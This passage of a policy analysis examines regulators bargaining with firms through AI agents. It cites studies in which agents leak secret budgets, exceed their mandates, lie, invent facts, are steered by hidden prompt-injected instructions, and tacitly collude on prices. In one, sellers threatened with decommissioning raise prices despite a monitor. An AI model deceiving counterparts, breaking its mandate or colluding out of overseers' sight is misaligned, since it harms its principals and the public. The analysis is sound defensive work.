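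Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, also found that an agent's role matters. They had nine models bargain over electronics, vehicles and property, using real retail prices. The baseline was DeepSeek-R1 negotiating with itself. Replacing the seller with one of three weaker models cut the average payment by 7–14%, while replacing the buyer raised it by only 1–2%. If the same pattern held in negotiations over emissions, a weak agent would disadvantage a regulator more than a plant.

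Some firms will also have better agents than others. A small plant with a cheap agent might pay $1,800 for the same 30 units that a large company's agent gets for $1,400. Neither firm would have broken a rule, but the agency would find it hard to defend the difference to the small plant's owner. Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School has a similar worry about consumers. Clubic reports that she thinks agents could help people who could never afford a negotiator, but would widen existing inequalities if the wealthy got the best ones first.

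### Giving away the limit

Zhu, Sun and colleagues gave each buyer's agent a budget and told it not to reveal the figure unless necessary. Some agents revealed it anyway, often because the seller's agent asked early in the conversation. In some trials the budget was 20% above the retail price. The seller's agent would then aim for the budget instead of the retail price, and the buyer's agent sometimes agreed to pay more than retail.

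GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini and the two DeepSeek models did not overpay in this way, but the four weaker models did. The experiment shows that an instruction to keep a secret can fail, but all nine models are now out of date, so it is a poor guide to how often a current model would fail.

A generous budget can also hurt the buyer even if no one discloses it. The buyers' agents got average discounts almost nine percentage points larger with the tightest budgets than with the most generous ones. When the budget was generous, they tended to accept any price they could afford, although they were told to get the lowest price possible.

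The riskiest information for the regulator's agent to hold is how much the regulator loses if there is no deal. A plant's agent that learned of the $500 blackout loss in the earlier shortage could refuse to pay even the $1,200 that covers the harm. The regulator's agent might also give in too early because it knew that anything above $700 was better than no deal. Researchers haven't tested either case with a regulator, but the other side would face the same temptation as in the shopping experiment.

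### Deals outside the mandate

The instructions in that experiment also forbade buyers' agents to exceed their budgets and sellers' agents to sell below cost. Some budgets were deliberately set below the seller's cost, so the only correct response was to refuse a deal. The table shows how often seven of the nine models broke these limits.

| Model | Bought over budget | Sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
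| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| o3 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| o4-mini | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 7.9% |

The two weakest models were the worst at following their instructions, but among the others, better negotiators were not consistently more obedient. o3 was the best negotiator overall, yet it broke its budget several times as often as GPT-4o-mini. An agency that chose an agent only by the prices it obtained could end up with one that sometimes ignored its mandate.

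Newer models are less likely to accept contracts that lose money for one side. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the weakest group of models did so in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle group in 0.6% and the flagships in none. For the regulator, the equivalent of such a contract would be selling 30 units for less than $1,200.

Even a 0.6% rate of loss-making deals could be too high for a regulator with many agents at work. If 100 plants each negotiated every half-hour, about 29 of the 4,800 negotiations each day would end in a loss-making deal. An agent that passed 1,000 trials without a failure could still have a true failure rate of 0.3%, which would mean about 14 such deals a day.

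For *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues tested whether models would reliably walk away when no deal could suit both sides, and dropped those that didn't. This and other filters reduced 326 candidates to 13, so the remaining models are probably better at refusing a bad deal than a typical model.

### Manipulation through messages

A language model receives both its principal's instructions and the other side's messages as text, and it has no fully reliable way to distinguish them. The other side can exploit this through prompt injection, which means including text in a message that the model will treat as an instruction.

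In a competition at MIT, participants wrote instructions for agents that then negotiated matters such as employment contracts and leases. Liang and Xu put the total at 182,812 negotiations, using instructions from 286 people. According to Clubic, one of the most effective agents got its opponents to reveal private information by hiding instructions in its messages. Vaccaro, who analysed the results, concluded that the tactics that work against an AI agent differ from those that work against a person. An official with 20 years of experience in negotiating permits might therefore read such messages without noticing anything wrong.

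Ordinary persuasion can work too. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of Claude ran a small shop in the company's office, and employees goaded it for fun into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. A power company would have much more to gain, and it could try a different argument every half-hour until one worked.

A regulator's agent might also have to read documents other than offers. To judge whether a factory needs 24 days to replace a seal, it would need the supplier's letter and perhaps the maintenance log. The firm could hide instructions to the agent in any document it submits, too. No published experiment appears to have tested this in a negotiation with a regulator, but the weakness comes from how the models process text, so it doesn't depend on the subject of the negotiation.

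The firm's agent may also lie outright. Zhu, Cui and colleagues checked their transcripts for deception and found lie rates of about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models from xAI had much lower rates, from single digits to the low teens. Bluffing is common in business-school exercises, so these models might lie less when dealing with a public authority. But agents can also invent facts for no clear purpose. In *Project Deal*, an agent arranging for someone to spend a day with a dog said it had replied slowly because it had been busy moving into a new home.

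Firms should worry about their agents inventing facts as much as regulators should. If a firm's agent invents a $600 start-up cost, the firm may have to answer for a false statement to a public authority, even though no employee made the statement or knew about it.

Anthropic is consulting law firms about negotiation standards for its agents, according to Clubic, which cites the *Financial Times*. The company wants to settle when an agent should go back to its user during a negotiation, and how wary it should be of the other side's AI without becoming paranoid. An agent that treated every unusual message as an attack would be hard to manipulate, but it would also reject a plant's honest warning that a turbine was about to fail.

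### Comparable models for both sides

An agency could try to remove the imbalance by requiring comparable models on both sides, or by paying for one as good as the firms'. The negotiations are short, so running the model probably wouldn't cost much. Keeping up with upgrades would be harder, because a firm can switch to a better model overnight, while an agency whose mandate is valid for only one tested version has to test the replacement first. Making firms wait for the agency would keep the models comparable, but it would also deny firms improvements that could make their agents more reliable.

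Using the same model on both sides wouldn't guarantee an even split either. If the self-play averages from Liang and Xu's experiment carried over to the $900 surplus, the plant would keep $360 with an OpenAI model on both sides and $630 with a Qwen model on both. The plant could also rehearse against a copy of the regulator's agent until it found the arguments that worked best.

A better test would be to run each candidate model in the regulator's role against the models that firms use. Anthropic did something similar for the book exchange by repeating every trading session dozens of times with different models and instructions. An agency could replay a year of negotiations in this way and estimate how much its current agent was losing. It would have to guess the plants' profit figures, though, and the accuracy of the estimate would depend on those guesses.

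A weaker model can also do better with help. Zhu, Cui and colleagues added one component that tracks what the other side seems to want and another that plans the next round. Gemini 2.5 Flash's joint-gain score on the job case rose from 0.754 to 0.860, while GPT-5 gained almost nothing. With both components, no model remained significantly worse than the students. The scores measure joint gain when both sides use the same model, so they don't show that a regulator would get a larger share of it.

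### Structured offers

The agents could fill in a form with the number of units, the payment and the half-hour instead of exchanging free text. If they exchange only numbers, they cannot receive hidden instructions from each other or accidentally reveal their budgets in a message. This is probably the strongest protection against manipulation, and it would be easy to introduce for a standard good such as an emissions permit.

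Limiting agents to a form for numerical offers would also change who gains. When Liang and Xu restricted their agents to such offers, the buyer's share rose from 41.9% to 51.3% with GPT-5-mini, but shifted towards sellers with Google's middle and flagship models. An agency that had tested its agent in conversation would therefore have to test it again with the form.

Using forms would lose much more in talks over compliance terms. A form designed for emissions has no space to say that a seal will arrive on the twenty-fourth day. The agency could add a field for delivery dates, but each new field requires it to predict which facts will matter, and bargaining is most useful when the agency can't predict them.

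As a compromise, a separate model could read the firm's documents and fill in the form, with no power to make or accept offers. A hidden instruction in the documents could still cause that model to enter a false date, but an official could later check the date against the supplier's letter. The instruction could not directly make the bargaining agent lower its price.

### Limits outside the agent's context

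A model's context is the text it can read while composing a reply, and a determined opponent may be able to extract anything in it. An agency could keep its limits out of the context and put them in an ordinary program that checks each deal before it takes effect. Because the agent never sees the limits, it can't reveal them, and the program applies them whatever the plant argues. Liang and Xu likewise conclude that weaker models need an automatic check that a contract is profitable.

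The agent would then negotiate without knowing the agency's limit. Suppose the agency's private minimum for 30 units is $1,400, and it has told its agent only to get a good price. The agent accepts $1,250, and the program blocks the deal. The plant raises its offer by $10 at a time until a deal goes through at $1,400. It has learned the limit from the refusals and paid no more than it had to. The agency could end the talks after two blocked deals, but it would then sometimes lose the whole $900 surplus because its own agent had accepted low offers too readily.

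It could also give the agent a higher target, say $1,600, while the program keeps the true limit. The program would then block fewer deals, and the results from shopping budgets suggest that the agent would bargain harder. But the agent might turn away a plant that could pay only $1,500, and the public would lose a deal worth up to $300 after covering the harm.

Withholding too much information from an agent would be worse. Anthropic says the book exchange fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about what people wanted, though they traded well. A regulator's agent that didn't know the harm was $40 a unit could not tell that selling 30 units was better than selling 50, and the agency may have to publish that figure anyway.

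The agent can choose the right quantity without knowing the cost of a blackout, so the agency can leave that figure out. In a shortage, a duty officer could then decide whether to accept less than the usual minimum, as long as they answer before the half-hour is over.

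## Collusion among the firms' agents

A regulator gets better terms when firms compete for what it offers. If two plants want the same permission to emit, an agency can sell it to the one that pays more. The agency loses this advantage if the firms' agents stop competing, which may happen without anyone at either firm planning it. Economists call this tacit collusion, in which rivals keep prices or profits high without an explicit agreement. Nearly all the research concerns agents that set prices or sell electricity, and no published experiment appears to have tested for tacit collusion among firms bargaining with a regulator.

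### How high prices can last without an agreement

Suppose two power plants each cost $40 a megawatt-hour to run, and either could supply the 100 megawatt-hours a town needs in each market interval. The lower bid wins the whole sale, and equal bids split it. If both plants bid $60, each sells 50 megawatt-hours and makes a profit of $1,000. If one bids $59, it sells all 100 and makes $1,900, while its rival makes nothing. In a single interval, each plant would therefore undercut the other until the price was close to $40.

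Repeated bidding can make undercutting unprofitable. Both agents see the price after each interval, so an agent that sold nothing at $60 can detect that its rival undercut it. Suppose it responds by bidding $42 for the next three intervals, which the rival has to match to sell anything, and then both agents return to $60. Each plant makes $100 an interval during this price war. Over the four intervals, the plant that undercut makes $2,200, compared with $4,000 if it had stayed at $60. As long as the prospect of a price war deters undercutting, no price war occurs that an observer could detect.

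Agents can learn this threat without anyone programming it. A Q-learner, a simple kind of learning agent, keeps a running estimate of the long-term profit from each price in each situation. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random. If it tries $59 against a rival that has learned to retaliate against price cuts, its profit jumps and then collapses, so it lowers its estimate for $59 and returns to $60.

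*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that pricing agents can learn to collude in a simulated market. The Q-learning agents could not communicate and were not instructed to collude, but they consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. When the researchers forced one agent to cut its price, its rival cut too, and both then gradually returned to the high price.

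Electricity markets seem particularly prone to collusion. Staff at the Australian Energy Market Commission, which makes the rules for the country's main electricity market, give several reasons. One company's power is identical to another's, new plants are expensive and slow to build, and customers hardly respond to the price. Companies also bid against each other every five minutes and can see a lot of published data. The ten largest companies generated nearly 80% of the market's power in 2023.

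### Telling collusion from market power

A high price doesn't prove collusion. If a power line is full, a plant on the far side can charge a lot because its customers have no alternative. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, looked for ways to distinguish high prices caused by collusion from those caused by congestion.

Researchers simulated four power plants on a network with seven connection points. Each plant had a learning agent that saw its own output, its own profit and the price at every point, but not the other plants' bids. They created 18 versions of the market by varying demand, the differences between the plants' costs, and whether the power lines had limited capacity. The agents practised for 100,000 rounds in each version. They generally charged modest markups when the lines had unlimited capacity and much higher markups when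 capacity was limited, especially if demand was high and the plants had similar costs.

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou then chose the three versions that looked most informative. Prices were fairly stable, the agents weren't all bidding the maximum, and at least one plant could have made more money immediately by changing its bid. They tested each version in three ways:

- They forced one plant to pursue immediate profit, and checked whether its rivals lowered their bids for a while and then raised them again.
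- They retrained the agents with very little memory and almost no interest in future profits, which should make it hard to learn to punish a rival.
- They let the plants take turns switching to whichever bid paid best at that moment, and checked whether profits rose at first but ended up lower than before.

| Version of the market | Rivals punish | Punishment depends on memory | Switching pays at first, then costs | Conclusion |
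|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low demand, large cost differences | Yes | Yes | Yes | Consistent with collusion |
| Low demand, medium cost differences | Yes, but only two of three rivals | Yes | Yes | Consistent with collusion |
| Medium demand, large cost differences | No | No punishment to begin with | No | Market power from full lines |

Collusion explains only part of the markup in the two positive results. When the agents lost their memory, they stopped punishing but mostly kept bidding high, so full power lines must explain some of the markup. Finding collusion in two out of three cases is also weak evidence of how common it would be, because the researchers picked the most suspicious cases and used a network that earlier researchers had designed to make collusion possible. The training method could also use information about all the plants at once, which real competitors would not share,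 although each agent bid on its own afterwards. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou call the results an alarm bell and say they are not conclusive.

### Batteries that share a bidding program

Rivals can also end up acting together because they buy the same software. Large batteries in Australia charge when solar power is plentiful and sell in the evening, and most owners leave the bidding to an autobidder. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) linked 42 batteries to 11 software providers. Two products, Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic, ran two-thirds of the battery capacity with an identified provider.

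Bids from batteries with the same provider changed in similar ways and at similar times. This could be innocent, since two owners who see the same forecast of scarce power at 7 p.m. both have good reason to save their charge until then. Eschenbaum therefore tested whether each battery's bids served its own owner's interest.

He took power that a battery had offered at slightly too high a price to sell, lowered the price of some of it to the market price, and reran the market with software that closely reproduces the official calculation. This showed how much the owner would have gained, after allowing for the value of keeping the charge for later, and how much other batteries would have lost because the market price fell. He repeated this for about 49,000 possible changes to the bids of 19 batteries between 4 p.m. and 10 p.m.

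Suppose an owner would gain $100 by selling more power now, but the lower price would cost other firms' batteries on the same software $120. An owner interested only in its own profit would sell. Holding back makes sense only if the software gives the other firms' profits a weight of at least 0.83 relative to the owner's. A weight of 0 means that only the owner's profit counts, and 1 means that the other firms' profits count equally. Eschenbaum estimated this weight from the bids.

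The estimated weight was at least 0.75, and usually 1, when a provider ran about 30% to 70% of the battery capacity that was bid close to the market price. Below 30% he found no such effect, although he had enough data to detect one that large. Above 70% a single owner usually dominated, so there were too few cases to test.

Eschenbaum could explain the restraint better with the batteries that shared a provider than with any of 500 artificial groups of batteries from other providers, matched for number and capacity. He made this comparison because a lower price hurts every battery, so any group might seem to benefit from the restraint. The effect was also strongest for bids that the software changed in the last 15 minutes, when forecasts are most accurate, so the result probably doesn't come only from judging the bids with hindsight.

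Some of Eschenbaum's evidence is weaker. For Fluence batteries at a share of 30–40%, an unobserved cost of $8 a megawatt-hour could explain the result, and his estimates of the value of stored power can be off by more than that. On the paper's measure, concern for other clients accounts for well under half of the unexplained restraint. Eschenbaum also inferred the software's goal from public bids without seeing its code, so he cannot tell whether anyone designed it to behave this way.

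He puts the cost to consumers at $5.5 million a year, presumably in Australian dollars, like the bids. That is small in a market that turns over billions, but it could be an underestimate because the calculation changes one battery's bid at a time. The cost could also grow as companies build more batteries. Batteries with a different owner received 83% of the profit that the restraint protected at other batteries on the same software. An authority that measured competition only by who owned the batteries would have treated those firms as independent.

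More public information had mixed effects. In July 2025, Australia started publishing how much charge the batteries in each region held five minutes earlier. Eschenbaum found a missed gain of more than $1 in the energy market in 21.7% of the battery intervals he sampled from before the change, compared with 8.8% of those from after it. But batteries that shared a provider also moved their bids more closely together. *Third-Party Pricing Algorithms and Information Sharing* (Aleksenko and Miklos-Thal, 2026) finds a similar tension in a theoretical model, where letting algorithms use rivals' information benefits society overall if each firm designs its own algorithm, but does harm if the firms use a common developer.

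### Language models that can talk to each other

Unlike these bidding programs, agents built on language models can discuss prices in plain English. Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, had five sellers and five buyers trade metal in lots over 30 rounds. Each lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, and the researchers took $90 as the competitive price. All the agents in the sessions below used GPT-4.1 and were told to make as much profit as possible.

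In most sessions, sellers could send each other one message a round. Some sellers also received a note from their chief executive threatening to decommission them if they didn't keep healthy margins. In other sessions, a separate model read the messages, and the researchers warned sellers that they would lose their trading licences if they colluded.

| Sellers' situation | Average price | Total profit |
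|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages and oversight | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages and pressure from the chief executive | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, oversight and pressure | $96.16 | $450 |

Sellers who could talk asked for higher prices, and their asking prices converged, but they sold less and made less money. There were only ten sessions in each of these two conditions, so the differences in average price and profit could be due to chance. The agents seem to have tried to collude but weren't very good at it.

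Pressure had a much clearer effect. It raised the average price by almost $6, and oversight then made virtually no difference. Nobody had told the agents to collude. A power company could get the same result if its mandate punishes its agent for low margins, even if the mandate also tells the agent to obey competition law. GPT-4.1 is now well out of date, though, and a newer model might respond more strongly to the threat to its licence, or collude more profitably.

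### Enforced cartels and habits

Agrawal and colleagues judged coordination partly by having another model read the sellers' reasoning. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, argue that neither reasoning nor prices can show whether agents are colluding, because that depends on how they would respond if one of them cheated. If the others would make cheating unprofitable, they are enforcing a cartel. Otherwise the agents are charging a high price without enforcing it, and any firm could profit by undercutting it.

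Pricing programs can drive up prices without a cartel and without punishing anyone, as a case from Amazon shows. According to the AEMC, one bookseller's program charged 1.27 times its competitors' average price, while another's charged 0.9983 times the lowest competing price. Because each program reacted to the other's price, prices rose by about 27% every round, and a textbook called *The Making of a Fly* eventually cost $23 million.

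To test for enforcement, Tran and Yu copy a running market, including each agent's history and the random numbers it will use. They force one agent in the copy to cut its price for a single period, then compare its rival's next price with the rival's price in the original market. If both firms charge 1.81 and one is forced down to 1.63, a rival that also drops to 1.63 has matched the cut in full. Even a firm that considers only its current profit would match 29–44% of such a cut, so Tran and Yu look for a larger response and check whether the agent that cut its price lost money.

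Q-learners passed this test in the pricing game that Calvano and colleagues used. They answered a price cut with one 1.3 times as large, and the agent that cut first ended up worse off. This supports the original finding that the agents really enforced collusion, at least in that game.

Tran and Yu also trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, by rewarding it for profit. What it learned depended on its opponent.

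| Training opponent | What the model learned | Two copies together | Result of a 10% price cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | To charge a fixed markup | Close to competitive prices | No response |
| A rival that copied its last price | To keep its price high | Twice their costs | No response, so the cut pays |
| A rival that often undercut it | To copy its rival's cuts | Twice their costs in most runs | Rival matches it, and the cut loses money in four of nine runs |

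The pairs that charged twice their costs made about one and a half times the competitive profit whether or not they enforced the price, so someone looking only at prices and profits could not have told which pairs enforced it. The last row also implies that if a developer trains an agent just to cope with a rival that undercuts it, the agent could sustain a cartel when a competitor installs a copy.

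Agents with no special training rarely punished each other. Of the nine that Tran and Yu tested in the pricing game, only GPT-5.2 did, and it reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions. It mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses. Other models mentioned them in up to 16% but never carried them out. A regulator that relied on what agents wrote would therefore have wrongly accused some of them.

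The distinction also affects the remedy. If high prices are a habit, a single new competitor with a better agent could bring them down. If rivals enforce high prices, they would probably start a price war against the newcomer, so the authority would have to make it harder for them to punish competitors. Tran and Yu warn that their results don't show that real trading systems are safe. They trained mostly tiny models in only two simple markets, and larger models might discover strategies that these never tried.

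### Reasons for doubt

Some researchers suspect that Q-learners often charge high prices because they learn badly. An agent that tries a low price when demand is weak may make little money and never try it again. It will then keep overcharging even if no rival would have punished a price cut. Tran and Yu found something similar when Q-learners traded a financial asset. The agents moved 86% of the way from competitive behaviour towards a cartel's, although no one punished cheating and cheating would have been profitable. Bad luck had led them to abandon aggressive trades too early. High prices hurt customers whatever the cause, but more capable agents should eventually notice the missed profit and compete for it.

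Learning also takes a long time. Q-learners typically need millions of rounds, and a million five-minute intervals last nine and a half years. Even the 100,000 rounds in Seredyński and Tsaousoglou's simulation, where demand and costs never changed, would take almost a year. A firm could train its agent in a simulator first, but the agent would learn how simulated rivals respond, and real ones might respond differently.

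In WattClarity's *Bidding algorithms*, Declan Kelly, a policy manager at the Australian energy company Flow Power, gives more practical reasons to doubt collusion. Battery owners set their own limits on the bidding software, and their aims differ because some batteries belong to larger portfolios and others have long-term contracts. If most batteries followed the same strategy, an owner could profit by using a different one. Kelly also thinks that software providers have little reason to risk breaking the law for a marginal gain to their customers, and that the market may be too complicated for tacit collusion.

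Eschenbaum's results weaken parts of this argument. He found the effect in the real market despite its complexity and the owners' different aims. He also thinks owners rarely override their software because working out a better bid is so hard, although he didn't measure how often they do. On the legal risk, Chan (2021) concluded in *Algorithmic Collusion and Australian Competition Law* that Australian law doesn't prohibit algorithmic collusion in this market.

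Evidence from petrol stations also suggests that the problem occurs outside simulations. The AEMC cites a German study in which stations' average margins rose by 9% after they adopted pricing algorithms, and by 29% where just two stations shared a postcode. Those figures don't show whether the stations were punishing each other for undercutting.

Kelly is more persuasive about the benefits of autobidders. Without them, the owner of a single battery would need a team of traders to compete, so they help small companies challenge the large generators that have long dominated the market. A ban that drove those companies out could easily cost consumers more than $5.5 million a year. Eschenbaum's threshold suggests a narrower remedy, limiting how much of the price-setting capacity any one provider can run.

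### What firms could do to a regulator

The rest of the argument is inferred from these markets. Firms that bargain separately with a regulator don't necessarily compete with each other. If an agency can sell permits for extra emissions to every plant that wants them, a plant gains nothing by outbidding its neighbour. Collusion becomes useful to the plants when the agency has a limited amount to sell, or when it uses one plant's choices to set another's terms.

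Suppose two identical plants would each gain $2,100 from 30 extra units, but the agency will allow only 30 in total because more would make the air unsafe. Those 30 units would do the public $1,200 of harm. If the plants' agents compete, they bid the payment up to nearly $2,100, and the public has a net gain of almost $900. If both agents refuse to offer more than $1,250 and take turns winning, the public's net gain is only $50, and each plant makes $850 every other half-hour.

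Each agent would have an incentive to offer $1,260 when it was the other's turn, which would earn its plant $840. But the other agent could respond with a bid of nearly $2,100 in the next half-hour, leaving almost no profit for whoever won. The cheater's plant would then have made about $840 over two half-hours instead of $850. Agents that bid against each other every half-hour and see who won could learn this the same way agents that sell power do.

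Publishing deals would make collusion easier. Public deals help a regulator stick to its position, as Schelling argued, but they also let each firm's agent see when the other has stopped colluding. An agency could delay publishing individual deals for a few months so that an agent couldn't respond quickly to a rival's cheating, but residents would have to wait just as long to see what the agency had agreed to.

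Firms' agents could also overstate their costs together. Under the agency's best menu in the earlier example, a strong plant keeps $200 whether it chooses honestly or pretends to be weak. One plant's pretence would barely affect the agency's estimate of how many plants are weak. But if every strong plant pretended, every plant would look weak to the agency, which might switch to offering 20 units for $1,200. Each strong plant would then keep $400, and the public would gain $400 from it instead of the $700 it would gain if the plants chose honestly.

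This form of collusion would be harder to stop than holding out together, because the firms wouldn't need to punish defectors. A plant that broke ranks and chose honestly under the original menu would gain almost nothing. Automated mitigation has a similar weakness where it relies on past bids, since rivals who raise their bids together also raise their own reference levels.

A shared provider could make either strategy more likely, because one program would be bargaining for several firms. The agency should ask who supplies each firm's agent as well as who owns the firm. It shouldn't assume that a provider that supplies fewer than 30% of the firms is harmless, because that figure comes from batteries in one market. The agency would also have reason to worry if its own agent came from the same provider as the firms' agents.

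### What competition law covers

American competition law mainly prohibits agreements between firms. The federal ban on price-fixing, in the Sherman Act, applies only when firms have entered some kind of contract, combination or conspiracy. Two firms whose agents separately learned to keep prices high probably wouldn't have broken that rule, but they could break it by agreeing to let the software coordinate them. The Federal Trade Commission has said that "price fixing by algorithm is still price fixing" (quoted in WattClarity's *Hot chips, algorithms and electricity markets*).

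The main American case concerns RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents to landlords. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the government sued in August 2024, alleging that competing landlords had unlawfully agreed to share confidential data through the software and to use it to align their rents. It also alleged that special rules in the software tended to push rents above competitive levels. RealPage settled in November 2025, and a judge approved the settlement in May 2026. WSOC-TV reports that RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing and that North Carolina's own case was continuing.

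The settlement generally bars RealPage from using competing landlords' confidential data when it recommends a rent. The company can still train its models on such data if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases. It can't stop landlords from rejecting a recommendation, and landlords who want to accept recommendations automatically have to set the conditions themselves. A monitor will check compliance for three years, and the government can extend that period by up to 18 months.

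These terms bind only RealPage, but the Justice Department says they rest partly on the principle that firms shouldn't set prices using insights from their competitors' confidential data. That principle might not cover the Australian batteries. Eschenbaum didn't show that the providers had shared confidential data between clients, and a program could give weight to all its clients' profits while using only public prices.

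California has gone further in some respects. *AB 325*, which took effect on 1 January 2026, forbids anyone to use or distribute a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or to coerce someone else into adopting the price or terms it recommends. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *California’s Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing*, an algorithm is common if it has at least two users and uses competitors' data, whether or not the data is confidential.

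The law also makes it easier to bring a case. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, a complaint needs only to make a conspiracy plausible and does not have to rule out that the firms acted independently. But Morgan Lewis (2025) notes that legislators dropped an earlier plan to ban pricing algorithms that use competitors' confidential data. Under the final version, sharing an algorithm is not illegal by itself, and the new rules would not cover two firms with separately designed agents.

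American law generally lets competitors lobby the government together, but it may not protect firms that agree to hold out against a regulator. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who defended poor clients in Washington, D.C., jointly refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court held that this was illegal price-fixing, even though the lawyers were trying to change government policy. By analogy, power companies could probably campaign together for looser emission limits, but they would take a serious legal risk if they agreed on the most that any of them would pay for a permit.

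The lawyers had an explicit agreement, but firms' agents might collude without one. The AEMC's staff say this leaves regulators with a trilemma: waiting for collusion to happen is unacceptable, detecting it may be prohibitively expensive, and banning the software would sacrifice its benefits. They recommend that Australia's energy and competition authorities work on a response together, and that the market publish only the information needed for efficient bidding.

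## Deals that are acceptable singly and harmful together, and the limits that contain them

Firms that compete honestly can still harm the public if a regulator judges each of their deals on its own. When the plant in the earlier example buys 30 extra units for $1,650, the regulator's agent subtracts $1,200 for the harm and records a gain of $450. That figure is right for one plant but may be badly wrong if dozens of plants make the same deal in the same half-hour.

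An agent can't detect the combined harm from inside its own negotiation. Protection has to come from hard limits, which a system outside the agents enforces and no deal between them can change.

### A cap on the total

Suppose 40 identical plants each buy 30 units, or 1,200 in all. The first 600 units do $40 of harm each, and the rest do $90 each because the air is already so dirty. The total harm is $78,000 and the plants pay $66,000, so the public loses $12,000. Yet the regulator's agents together report a gain of $18,000, because each used the $40 figure in its mandate.

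The plants gain $18,000, which leaves a total surplus of $6,000. If the agency caps the total at 600 units and shares them equally, each plant gets 15. The 600 units are worth $51,000 to the plants and do $24,000 of harm, so the surplus rises to $27,000. A looser cap would lower the surplus, because the next unit is worth about $70 to a plant and does $90 of harm.

Selling the units first come, first served would waste part of this gain. The first 20 plants would buy 30 units each, the rest would get nothing, and the surplus would be only $18,000. Firms would also compete to have the fastest agent instead of the best use for the permission. The agency could avoid this by charging everyone $70 a unit, the price at which each plant wants 15. A single price also works if the plants differ, as long as the agency can find the price at which they want 600 units in total.

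To enforce the cap, the agency needs a running counter, an ordinary program that starts each half-hour at 600. When two agents agree on a deal, they send the quantity to the counter, which subtracts it if enough units remain and otherwise refuses the deal. The counter has to finish one request before it reads the next. If it handled two at once, two agents could both sell the same last ten units.

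A counter tracks what the agency has sold, which may differ from what the plants emit. If every plant emitted two units more than it bought, the total would be 680 and the extra harm $7,200. The agency could set the cap a little below 600 to allow for this. If the harm builds up over time, it would also need a daily or yearly counter.

Agents probably wouldn't stay under a safe total voluntarily. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a simulation called GovSim in which groups of language models shared a fishery, a pasture or a polluted environment. Given neutral instructions, the models usually exhausted the resource quickly, although they could have sustained it. Better instructions might help, but a firm that tells its agent to hold back will lose out to firms that don't. Reid and colleagues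 therefore want the shared system to ration or price the resource.

The cap could also change as conditions do. *Mean-Field Model for Pollution Abatement via Cap and Trade Mechanism* (Bonesini and Lanaro, 2026) analyses a regulator that continuously adjusts the supply of permits through an auction, weighing emissions against output. Each firm has an account that rises when it buys permits and falls as it emits. The work is theoretical and assumes that no firm is large enough to influence the price, which may be reasonable for a continent-wide carbon market but not for a town with two power plants.

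### Caps for each neighbourhood

A regional cap doesn't control where the pollution ends up. Suppose ten of the 40 plants are in one valley and are more profitable than the others. Each of these ten gains 140x − x² dollars from x units. The price that sells exactly 600 units is now $80. The valley's plants buy 30 units each and the other plants buy 10 each, so the valley gets 300 units instead of 150. Its residents take no part in the deals and may be much worse off, even though the regional total hasn't changed.

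RECLAIM, the emissions market that the Los Angeles area's air quality agency set up in 1994, provides the best-known evidence on whether trading creates such hot spots. It replaced more than 40 conventional rules and initially covered 392 facilities. Each credit let its holder emit one pound of pollution within a particular 12-month period.

In *What Do Emissions Markets Deliver and to Whom?*, Fowlie, Holland and Mansur (2011) compared RECLAIM facilities with similar ones elsewhere in California that still followed conventional rules. They estimated that RECLAIM facilities emitted about 20% less than they would have under those rules. The reductions did not vary significantly with the income or race of nearby residents.

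In *Who Wins from Emissions Trading?*, Grainger and Ruangmas (2017) objected that Fowlie and colleagues had defined "nearby" by drawing circles around each facility, which ignores how wind and hills affect where pollution goes. When they modeled how the pollution spread, they found that poorer areas got smaller reductions than richer areas with the same racial and ethnic mix. At a given poverty rate, areas with more Hispanic residents got smaller reductions and areas with more Black residents got larger ones. Some census blocks appear to have ended up with more pollution than they would have had under conventional rules.

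The two studies disagree less than it seems. Grainger and Ruangmas left out power plants, which were not in the market for the whole period. When they include the plants, the differences between groups are no longer significant. In their simple averages, emissions fell relative to conventional rules by 14.9 tons at facilities affecting people below the poverty line and by 14.6 tons at those affecting high-income residents. The gap between rich and poor areas appears only after they adjust for race and ethnicity.

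In *On the measurement of environmental inequality*, Mansur and Sheriff estimated each resident's exposure by adding up the emissions from all the facilities around them. They found that every demographic group was better off under RECLAIM than under conventional rules, and saw no sign that a group's average improvement hid worse hot spots within it. However, high-income and white residents fared better than low-income residents and some minority groups.

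On this evidence, RECLAIM did not generally push pollution into poor neighbourhoods. But a group's average doesn't help people on a block where pollution rose. This could happen under another Los Angeles scheme, which in the 1990s let oil companies scrap old cars instead of capturing the fumes that escaped when they loaded tankers. The cars' emissions had been spread across the region, whereas the fumes stayed near the terminals.

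A local cap addresses this. If the agency allows at most 200 units in the valley, a deal there has to stay within two caps, one for the valley and one for the region. The local cap moves 100 units to plants elsewhere and reduces the plants' combined gain from $60,000 to about $58,700, a loss of roughly $13 for each unit moved. The cap is worth having if a unit does at least $13 more harm in the valley than outside it.

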